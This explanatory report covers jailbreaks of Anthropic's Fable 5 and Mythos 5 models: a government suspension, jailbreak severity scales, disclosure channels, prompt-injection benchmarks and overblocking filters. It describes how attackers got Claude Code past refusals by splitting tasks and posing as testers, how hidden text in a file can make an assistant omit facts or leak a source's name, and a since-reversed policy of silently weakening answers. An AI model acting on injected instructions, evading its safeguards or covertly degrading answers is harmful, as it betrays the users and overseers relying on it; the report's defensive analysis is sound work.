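Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep those abilities from the public, so a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would matter more than one of an ordinary chat assistant.

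Within three days, people had reported several possible jailbreaks to Anthropic. In a statement that IT-Online reproduced, the company said these had produced either harmless replies or minor findings. A screenshot on social media cannot show whether Fable 5, or an older model, would have answered the same request without a jailbreak. Neither the early claims nor FAR.AI's tests in July established that a universal jailbreak existed.

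At 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

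On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Journalists including Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounded this down to two weeks.

The government's reasons are known mainly at second hand. Anthropic said that the directive gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic later confirmed that the directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

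According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and return Fable to general release. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a later post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. These remarks confirm that officials took the bypass seriously but don't specify what harm officials thought it could cause.

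### What the Amazon finding showed

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of the exploit.

This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report added little to the tools already available. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a demonstration shows only the minimum a jailbreak can do. A method that uncovers easy flaws might also uncover difficult ones if someone tried it on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5, but outsiders have to rely largely on the company's word.

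The exploit code also complicates Anthropic's account, which describes the finding as routine defensive work that its filter blocks only as a safety margin. Anthropic's own list of cybersecurity uses puts exploit development in the high-risk group, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The filter therefore seems to have missed something it was supposed to stop, even if the code was of little use to an attacker. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only minor, known flaws. Its fuller account on 30 June mentioned the exploit code.

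Tom's Hardware reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new classifier, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were already strong when the government restricted the model, and one narrow bypass was a poor measure of their overall strength.

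Anthropic also objected to the principle, arguing that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, since every provider's safeguards have such weaknesses. Evidence from other models supports this. But a narrow jailbreak of an unusually capable model can still be dangerous, depending on what it unlocks, so the argument does not show that the government was wrong to investigate. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so under a law, with transparent procedures and technical evidence.

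The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that when the model returned, Anthropic promised to give government partners access to its most capable models before release, report significant jailbreaks to them quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. One reported bypass led to these commitments as well as to the new classifier and its extra false positives.

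### From four scores to one level

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, for critical ones. An assessor works through four questions:

1. **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools and information already available? The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if only some of the output works and an expert has to pick out the useful parts. If the gain is zero, the assessment stops and the result is CJS-0.
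2. **Breadth.** On how many distinct targets or kinds of attack does the same technique work? A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
3. **Ease of weaponisation.** How much effort does it take to turn a known technique into a working attack? This concerns skill in using language models, while capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity.
4. **Discoverability.** How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? One already in public circulation gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score 0.

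The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a provisional level. Developers can raise this level if the total seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. For example, they might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if they could not block the jailbreak quickly.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they stand for. If each point multiplied the risk by a fixed factor r, then

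risk ∝ r^(g + b + w + d)

where g, b, w and d are the scores for capability gain, breadth, weaponisation and discoverability. Anthropic doesn't give a value for r, and the scores are judgements, so this formula explains the idea behind the scale and cannot measure actual risk.

Because the scores are added, very different jailbreaks can also get the same total. Suppose one scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 0 for the other two factors, while another scores 1 for capability gain, 0 for breadth and 2 for each of the others. Both total 5, but the first gives experts powerful help through a technique that is hard to find and use, while the second is easy to find and use but adds little capability. The power to raise a jailbreak's level is meant partly for cases like the first.

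The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its own framework for scoring jailbreaks in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four components as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which closely match Anthropic's. Developers can use the scores to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Forum called the framework an initial release, to be tested on different jailbreaks, and invited comments until 21 December.

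### The same discovery, five years apart

Anthropic illustrates the role of existing tools with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers and affected a vast number of systems.

In two versions of the example, this happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives an attacker a large advantage, so Anthropic rates it as more severe. In another version, someone gets the same result from a model today. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The assessor stops there and records CJS-0.

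Software engineers rate flaws in programs on a comparable scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need something similar, because nobody can fully solve the problem and people need a shared way to decide what to fix first. Log4Shell's CVSS base score was 10 in 2021 and is still 10, because it describes what the flaw allows on an unrepaired system. A jailbreak's score, however, can change over time, because it describes how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do.

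By this standard, the Amazon finding would probably have scored zero or close to it, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic proposed the scale after the suspension, and such a score would have supported its side of the dispute. That doesn't make the method wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the developers to check how they apply it.

### When the baseline moves

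A jailbreak's severity rating can fall while the danger stays the same or grows. Suppose one jailbroken model can teach people a new kind of attack, and 100 people know how to jailbreak it. The jailbreak's capability gain is high. If ten free models offer the same help to 10,000 people a year later, the gain from the original jailbreak falls to zero, even though many more people can carry out the attack.

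This method can be defended on the grounds that developers can use it to see where their own work would help. Blocking one route to an ability that is freely available elsewhere prevents little harm, and it also keeps that ability from people who repair software. The total danger matters more to governments and to those who run vulnerable systems. A low score should not reassure either group, because it can mean either that an ability is harmless or that everyone already has it. Publishing each score with its date and the tools used for comparison would make it easier to tell which is true.

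It is less clear what should count as an existing tool. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing to models that it said could find the flaws without a bypass. But an attacker can also jailbreak another company's model, and FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If assessors counted everything a jailbroken Grok could do, one company's weak safeguards would lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at every other company. Several providers could each call their own jailbreaks minor by pointing to the others. Counting only what models do without a jailbreak would avoid this circularity, but it would overstate what some attackers gain.

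Both frameworks cover only cybersecurity, so they provide no level for a jailbreak that obtains help with a biological weapon, and existing software tools are a poor comparison for judging such help. The four questions could be adapted, and other organisations already score a wider range of harms. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes the method used by 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks. The method covers illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations. For each kind of harm, 0DIN scores how much prohibited content a model produces from 0 to 100, and combines these scores into an overall rating from 0 to 10. Measuring the content itself avoids the problem of the moving baseline, but it can give a high score to information that anyone could look up.

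According to Microsoft guidance summarised by Kumari, the severity of an incident depends on its consequences as well as the technique. The same jailbreak could produce an offensive paragraph in a simple chatbot, or lead to the theft of customer records if the model can access them. The severity scales rate the technique, so a business also has to consider what its system allows the model to do.

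Developers help write these scales and also apply them, and a developer that advertises its safeguards has an incentive to rate a jailbreak as minor. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level gives limited protection, because it applies only after someone has scored the four components. The decision to score capability gain as zero matters most, because it ends the assessment. Involving competing companies may expose an obvious attempt to favour one of them, but all of them benefit if jailbreaks in general look less serious. An independent assessor could address this conflict of interest better than more detailed questions could.

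### Reporting a jailbreak

Amazon's researchers work for one of Anthropic's partners. Someone without such connections may struggle to report a jailbreak at all, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. They described the following channels in August 2026, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

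| Developer | Channel for outside researchers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty programme | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5 only) | Reporting programme on HackerOne | Open to anyone, without payment or a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, CBRN | Bounty programme | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
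| Google | Feedback and legal forms in its products | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Excluded from its bounty programme |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

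Researchers also face legal risks, because finding a jailbreak usually means requesting material that the provider's terms prohibit. Software companies often promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, but these promises may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes jailbreaks from its programme. Developers also have a legal reason not to acknowledge a report, since a written record of a dangerous weakness could later help someone sue them for negligence.

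The non-disclosure agreements are the most disputed obstacle. Participants in Anthropic's CBRN programme may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, replies and findings. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may therefore be unable to warn that competitor.

Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working jailbreak for weapons information would give it to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and want companies to keep full prompts and harmful replies confidential, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also allow reports to governments and to every affected company. Anthropic's cyber programme already permits much of this. Participants can publish once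 they have agreed the timing with the company, and they can report the same jailbreak elsewhere.

Google argues that reporting programmes are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports this, since Anthropic trained a classifier against the reported technique in under three weeks. But a classifier only makes an attack less likely to work and may miss a variation, whereas a software update can remove a flaw completely. It can therefore be hard to decide when a jailbreak is fixed well enough to publish.

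They propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them by a public standard and notify all affected developers. Software security has had one since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which also arranges how long researchers wait before publishing. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre. FLARE-AI still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

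Both authors have a stake in this debate, because they find jailbreaks and FAR.AI tests models for developers. Their account of the companies' rules rests largely on published terms that others can check, but their claim that companies understate severity is harder to test because the grading is secret. A public standard and an independent appeal would help settle the question.

### Jailbreaks in real attacks

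The best-documented case of serious misuse began before any of these scales existed. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. It got past Claude's refusals by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless and by pretending to carry out legitimate security tests. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions.

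The model also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. Its output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work, or public information labelled as a secret discovery. A person still had to check its results, which would lower the capability gain on Anthropic's later scale. Anthropic detected the campaign through monitoring, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Refusal training had failed to prevent the attack, and monitoring limited it only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

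Other evidence is less detailed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning. Such training does not establish that the models' answers were correct or that the answers made an attack possible.

Published cases are a poor guide to how common such misuse is. Providers find them by examining activity on their own services, so they miss attackers who avoid detection or run an open-weight model themselves. When investigators recover the conversations, they still have to work out what the attackers could have done without the model.

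## What jailbreaks mean for journalists, educators and other users

Most people who use a chat assistant never try to jailbreak it, and other people's jailbreaks do not change the answers they get. An attacker's prompt appears only in the attacker's conversation and does not change the model's weights, so a teacher who asks the same model about photosynthesis a minute later gets the answer she would have got anyway.

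Safeguards also do little to make an answer true. Refusal training and filters deal with prohibited subjects such as malware. If a model invents a quotation from a minister or gives the wrong year for a law, a filter is unlikely to block it, because the text contains nothing prohibited. A reporter has to check a fact from a well-protected model as carefully as one from a model that answers everything.

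Jailbreaks can affect people who have nothing to do with them. Reporters and teachers may have to check false material written with a jailbroken model. Instructions hidden in a document can make an assistant act against the interests of the person who opened it. Pupils may try to get round the rules of a classroom tool. Providers respond to jailbreaks with stricter filters and longer record-keeping, which affect all users.

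### False material from bypassed models

Researchers have shown that jailbreaks can make many models write disinformation. The Indian Express describes a 2025 test in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Their prompts about misinformation worked every time on the models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and more than 80 per cent of the time on those from Google and OpenAI.

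A team at the University of Technology Sydney got a commercial model to plan a campaign against an Australian political party by calling the request a "simulation". The model produced visuals, hashtags and posts adapted to different social networks, which would otherwise have taken a writer and a designer. Anyone can write a false post by hand, so an attacker who jailbreaks a model mainly gains speed and volume.

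Both experiments measured what a model would produce. To do harm, the material also has to reach people and persuade some of them, and a jailbreak's success rate doesn't measure either. The Indian Express writes that weak safeguards have already led to the spread of fake interviews and fabricated wartime evidence, but it doesn't trace any example to a jailbroken model. Some of this material may have come from open-weight models whose users had removed the refusal training. Some may not have required a bypass, since a model will usually write an interview with an imaginary politician, and a person can then put in a real name.

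Knowing whether a model wrote a text seldom settles whether it is true, since a chatbot can draft an accurate press release and people also write false ones. Volume is a more serious problem because fact-checkers have limited time. A fact-checking desk can reduce its work by grouping posts that make the same claim, because 500 versions of one false claim still contain only one claim to check.

### Instructions hidden in a leaked file

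Prompt injection, which the US standards institute NIST also calls agent hijacking, is a more direct danger to the user.

Suppose a reporter asks an assistant to summarise a 200-page file from an anonymous source. The file contains an instruction, in tiny white type, to leave out every mention of a certain company. A person would probably miss it, but the assistant reads it along with everything else. The assistant needs no special access to follow the instruction, and the reporter gets a fluent summary that never mentions the company.

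If the assistant can also read the reporter's email and open web pages, the attacker could instruct it to look for the source's name and send the name to an outside address. The attacker may be someone other than the source. For example, someone inside the company might have prepared the document as a trap and waited for an employee to leak it.

A reporter may never notice that an AI agent has been compromised. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the British and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success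 rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent, depending on the model.

Gray Swan's tracker showed a much wider spread in December 2026. iAfrica and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report these figures. iAfrica describes the measure as the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attacks succeeded.

| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3 |
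| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3 |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. A newsroom that runs an open-weight model on its own computer keeps confidential files away from any provider, but the model may follow hidden instructions much more readily. The risk is smaller if the computer has no connection to the internet or to anyone's email, because the instructions can then distort a summary but cannot make the model send anything out.

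*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports results from July 2026 in which the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose tenfold, from 0.2 per cent for one attempt to 2.0 per cent within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan was using version 2.0 of the benchmark by December, so these figures may come from an earlier version and can't show whether Opus 5 is safer than the Gemini models in the table.

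All of these rates apply to material that contains an attack, and most documents don't. A single malicious file has a small chance of working on Opus 5 at the first attempt, but an attacker can send the same file to many people. If 1,000 reporters opened it with an assistant that fails 0.2 per cent of the time, the attack would compromise about two of their assistants.

A low failure rate in one test may not carry over to another. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office assistants in 147 hostile scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Simon Segal work for Alice, which sells AI security and so has an interest in alarming results. Still, the gap between a failure rate of 2 per cent and one above 50 per cent is a good reason to check whether a published test resembles the intended use. Attackers are also changing their methods.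 Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that they now use long passages resembling program code, which models treat as genuine instructions.

### Pupils and classroom assistants

A classroom assistant is often a general-purpose model with a system prompt written by the company that sells the product. The prompt might tell the model to give hints instead of answers and to stay on the syllabus. These rules work only if the model follows them. The provider's filters don't help much because they screen for things like weapons and malware, so they wouldn't block a finished essay on *Macbeth*.

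A pupil who wants an essay written for them may not need to jailbreak an AI tutor, since an ordinary chat assistant will write it. A tutor's rules against giving answers can help a pupil who wants to learn, but a school shouldn't rely on them to make homework a fair test. A fair test requires some work in the classroom, or a conversation in which the pupil explains what they wrote.

Schools are responsible for unsuitable content produced by the tools they give children, but a provider's fix may not reach the product a school buys. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. Anthropic dealt with most of this by changing the system prompt on its own site, Claude.ai, and planned to address it when training later models.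 A company that builds a school product on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it would have to add similar protection itself.

Even rare failures add up across a school. If 600 pupils each sent 20 messages a week and one message in 2,000 got an unsuitable reply, the school would have about six unsuitable replies a week. There would be more if some pupils tried to get them.

A trial can detect common failures but not rare ones. If a teacher sends 300 varied messages and sees no unsuitable reply, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 per cent, which would still allow 120 unsuitable replies a week in this school. Showing that the rate is below one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 messages without a failure. That is too many for a teacher to send in an afternoon, but a supplier can run such a test, and a school can reasonably ask to see the results.

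The teacher's own test is still worth doing, especially if it includes what the supplier might have left out. It should continue after the first refusal, because pupils will keep trying. It should also include ordinary questions on difficult parts of the syllabus, such as genocide, drugs or sexual health, to check whether the tool refuses to answer them.

### Questions that the filters block

Strict filters affect some users much more than others. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the model's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but a reporter who covers computer crime will trigger them far more often than one who covers football.

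A reporter investigating a ransomware gang can get a model's help with background but lose that help when trying to find out something new. Anthropic lists news, policy, education, questions about historical software flaws and taking malicious programs apart to see what they do among the uses its cybersecurity classifiers should allow. It counts identifying the people behind a network and researching the dark web, where such gangs often advertise, as low-risk dual uses, but still blocks a large fraction of them. The classifiers should always block requests to build a working attack, even if the reporter only wants to confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

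Biology teachers had a similar problem when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on narrower rules. In the company's own tests, this cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent. Much of the benefit went to everyday health and educational questions. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including some in virology and toxicology, still trigger the classifier, which could matter to a reporter investigating a laboratory accident or a poisoning.

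When these classifiers block a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which usually disrupts the user less than an outright refusal. Anthropic explains that users can also turn this switching off, in which case the conversation pauses and they can edit the message or choose another model. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface get no automatic replacement by default, so an educational product built this way might return an error unless its developer has planned for blocked requests.

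Legitimate users may benefit when a developer leaves a weakness open. The Indian Express reports that the security firm LayerX could get Claude to attack a network by saying that the attack was a test. Closing that gap might also stop companies from using Claude to test their own networks. Claiming to be a reporter raises the same difficulty, because anyone can do it. Anthropic deals with this in cybersecurity and biology by checking who its users are and relaxing some safeguards for those it approves. Without a similar arrangement, journalists have to work within the limits set for the public.

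### Confidential sources and stored conversations

Anthropic's rule that it must keep conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days affected organisations with a zero-retention agreement, a narrower group than the protests might suggest. Anthropic had previously kept no copy of these organisations' conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule changed nothing for people with personal accounts, because the company already stored their conversations. A newspaper with a zero-retention agreement therefore lost that protection if it used Fable 5, but nothing changed for a freelance reporter with an ordinary subscription.

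Anthropic says that by default its staff can't read the stored conversations, that it doesn't train models on them, and that a secure log records every time a reviewer opens one. It deletes them after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. These exceptions matter for journalists because an automated system might well flag a leaked file about hacking or weapons, which can lead to human review and longer storage. Storing conversations also means that a court can demand them.

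Pressure from customers led Anthropic to change its data retention requirement within three months. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that regulated businesses such as banks and law firms had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready.

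This would be a real improvement for a newsroom, because its own editors and lawyers would control the record. But someone trying to identify a source could still demand the record from the newspaper instead of from Anthropic. Deleting the source's name before uploading a file also gives only partial protection, since job titles, dates and turns of phrase can identify a person.

### A model that disappears

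Users of Fable 5 also learned how quickly a model can become unavailable. Less than five hours after the US government's order reached Anthropic in June 2026, programs that called the model were getting error messages directing them to Claude Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

The older model was still available, so a user who only wanted a summary or a lesson plan could carry on. Switching was harder for anyone in the middle of a long project. If a team has used one model to sort 10,000 of 20,000 documents, switching to another may change how the rest are sorted. To check, the team would have to run a sample of the sorted documents through the new model and compare the results. They can do this only if they have kept the instructions, the documents and the first model's answers somewhere other than the provider's website.

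### Answers weakened without notice

For its first two days on sale, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see, unlike a blocked request or a withdrawn model. It applied to requests for help building the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic added it because it did not want to speed up competitors who might have weaker safeguards.

According to the original system card, the technical document that Anthropic publishes with a model, Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by methods such as changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would not tell the user. It estimated that this would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic (Fortune, 2026), or about one request in 3,300.

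Developers protested as soon as they noticed the passage, and Anthropic reversed the policy by 11 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests now go to a less capable model and users see a notice, as with cybersecurity and biology requests.

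The explanation makes technical sense, because attackers do learn from visible refusals. But the policy harmed people who had no way of detecting it. Someone who gets a refusal can try another tool, while someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may believe that the problem is harder, or the model worse, than it is. A researcher or reporter comparing Fable 5 with its competitors on this kind of work would have published a misleading result in good faith.

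Few teachers or reporters would have made such requests, and Anthropic had disclosed the practice, although AI Central notes that it did so on page 13 of a 319-page document. The restriction also remains. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. For other users, the episode matters mainly as a precedent, since it showed that a provider can lower the quality of particular answers without any visible sign. Anthropic's *System Card* now lists the change among its corrections, and its section on safeguards describes only the new behaviour. A dated copy of the original document would therefore be useful to anyone who reports on these policies.

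### Precautions

Users who take a claim from an assistant, or from text an assistant may have written, should trace it to a document, person or dataset that exists independently of the assistant. Asking the assistant for page numbers makes this quicker. Tracing claims catches false statements in a summary, but it doesn't reveal what the summary left out.

Reading a few pages at random is a poor way to find omissions. If the assistant has left out five important pages of a 200-page file, a reporter who reads 20 pages at random has only a 41 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Searching the file for the names of people and companies works better, as long as the text is searchable. If a whole story depends on a document, someone should read all of it.

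Confidential and untrusted material need separate handling. An assistant that opens a stranger's file should have no access to email, contacts or other stories, and no way to send anything out. If instructions hidden in the file hijack the assistant, the attacker can spoil one summary but cannot use it to expose a source. The most sensitive files may be unsuitable for any outside service, whatever its data retention policy.

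Before buying a product, a newsroom or school should find out what is inside it. The name of a well-known model is not enough, because the system prompt, the filters and the model's settings all affect how it behaves. Developers' safety documents are also hard to compare. VentureBeat set out the published tests of four companies and found that they used different benchmarks and reported them in different kinds of documents. Useful questions for the seller include:

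- Which model and version answers, and does another model sometimes replace it? Does the user see when that happens?
- Which filters are switched on, and who can change them?
- How did this product, with its own settings, perform in prompt-injection tests, and how many attempts did the attackers have?
- What does "zero retention" cover? Willing points out that a provider may delete prompts and replies but keep logs or safety records.
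- Who can read the stored data, who holds the encryption keys, and which country's courts have power over it?

A school should repeat its own tests when the supplier changes the model, since an update can change which requests the tool refuses. Pupils also need to know which adult to tell about a disturbing reply, and that adult needs access to the conversation.

An assistant should also need a person's approval before doing anything that can't easily be undone, such as publishing an article, sending a message or contacting a parent. The person approving it has to see the actual message and its recipient, because a successful injection can also falsify the assistant's description of what it is about to do.
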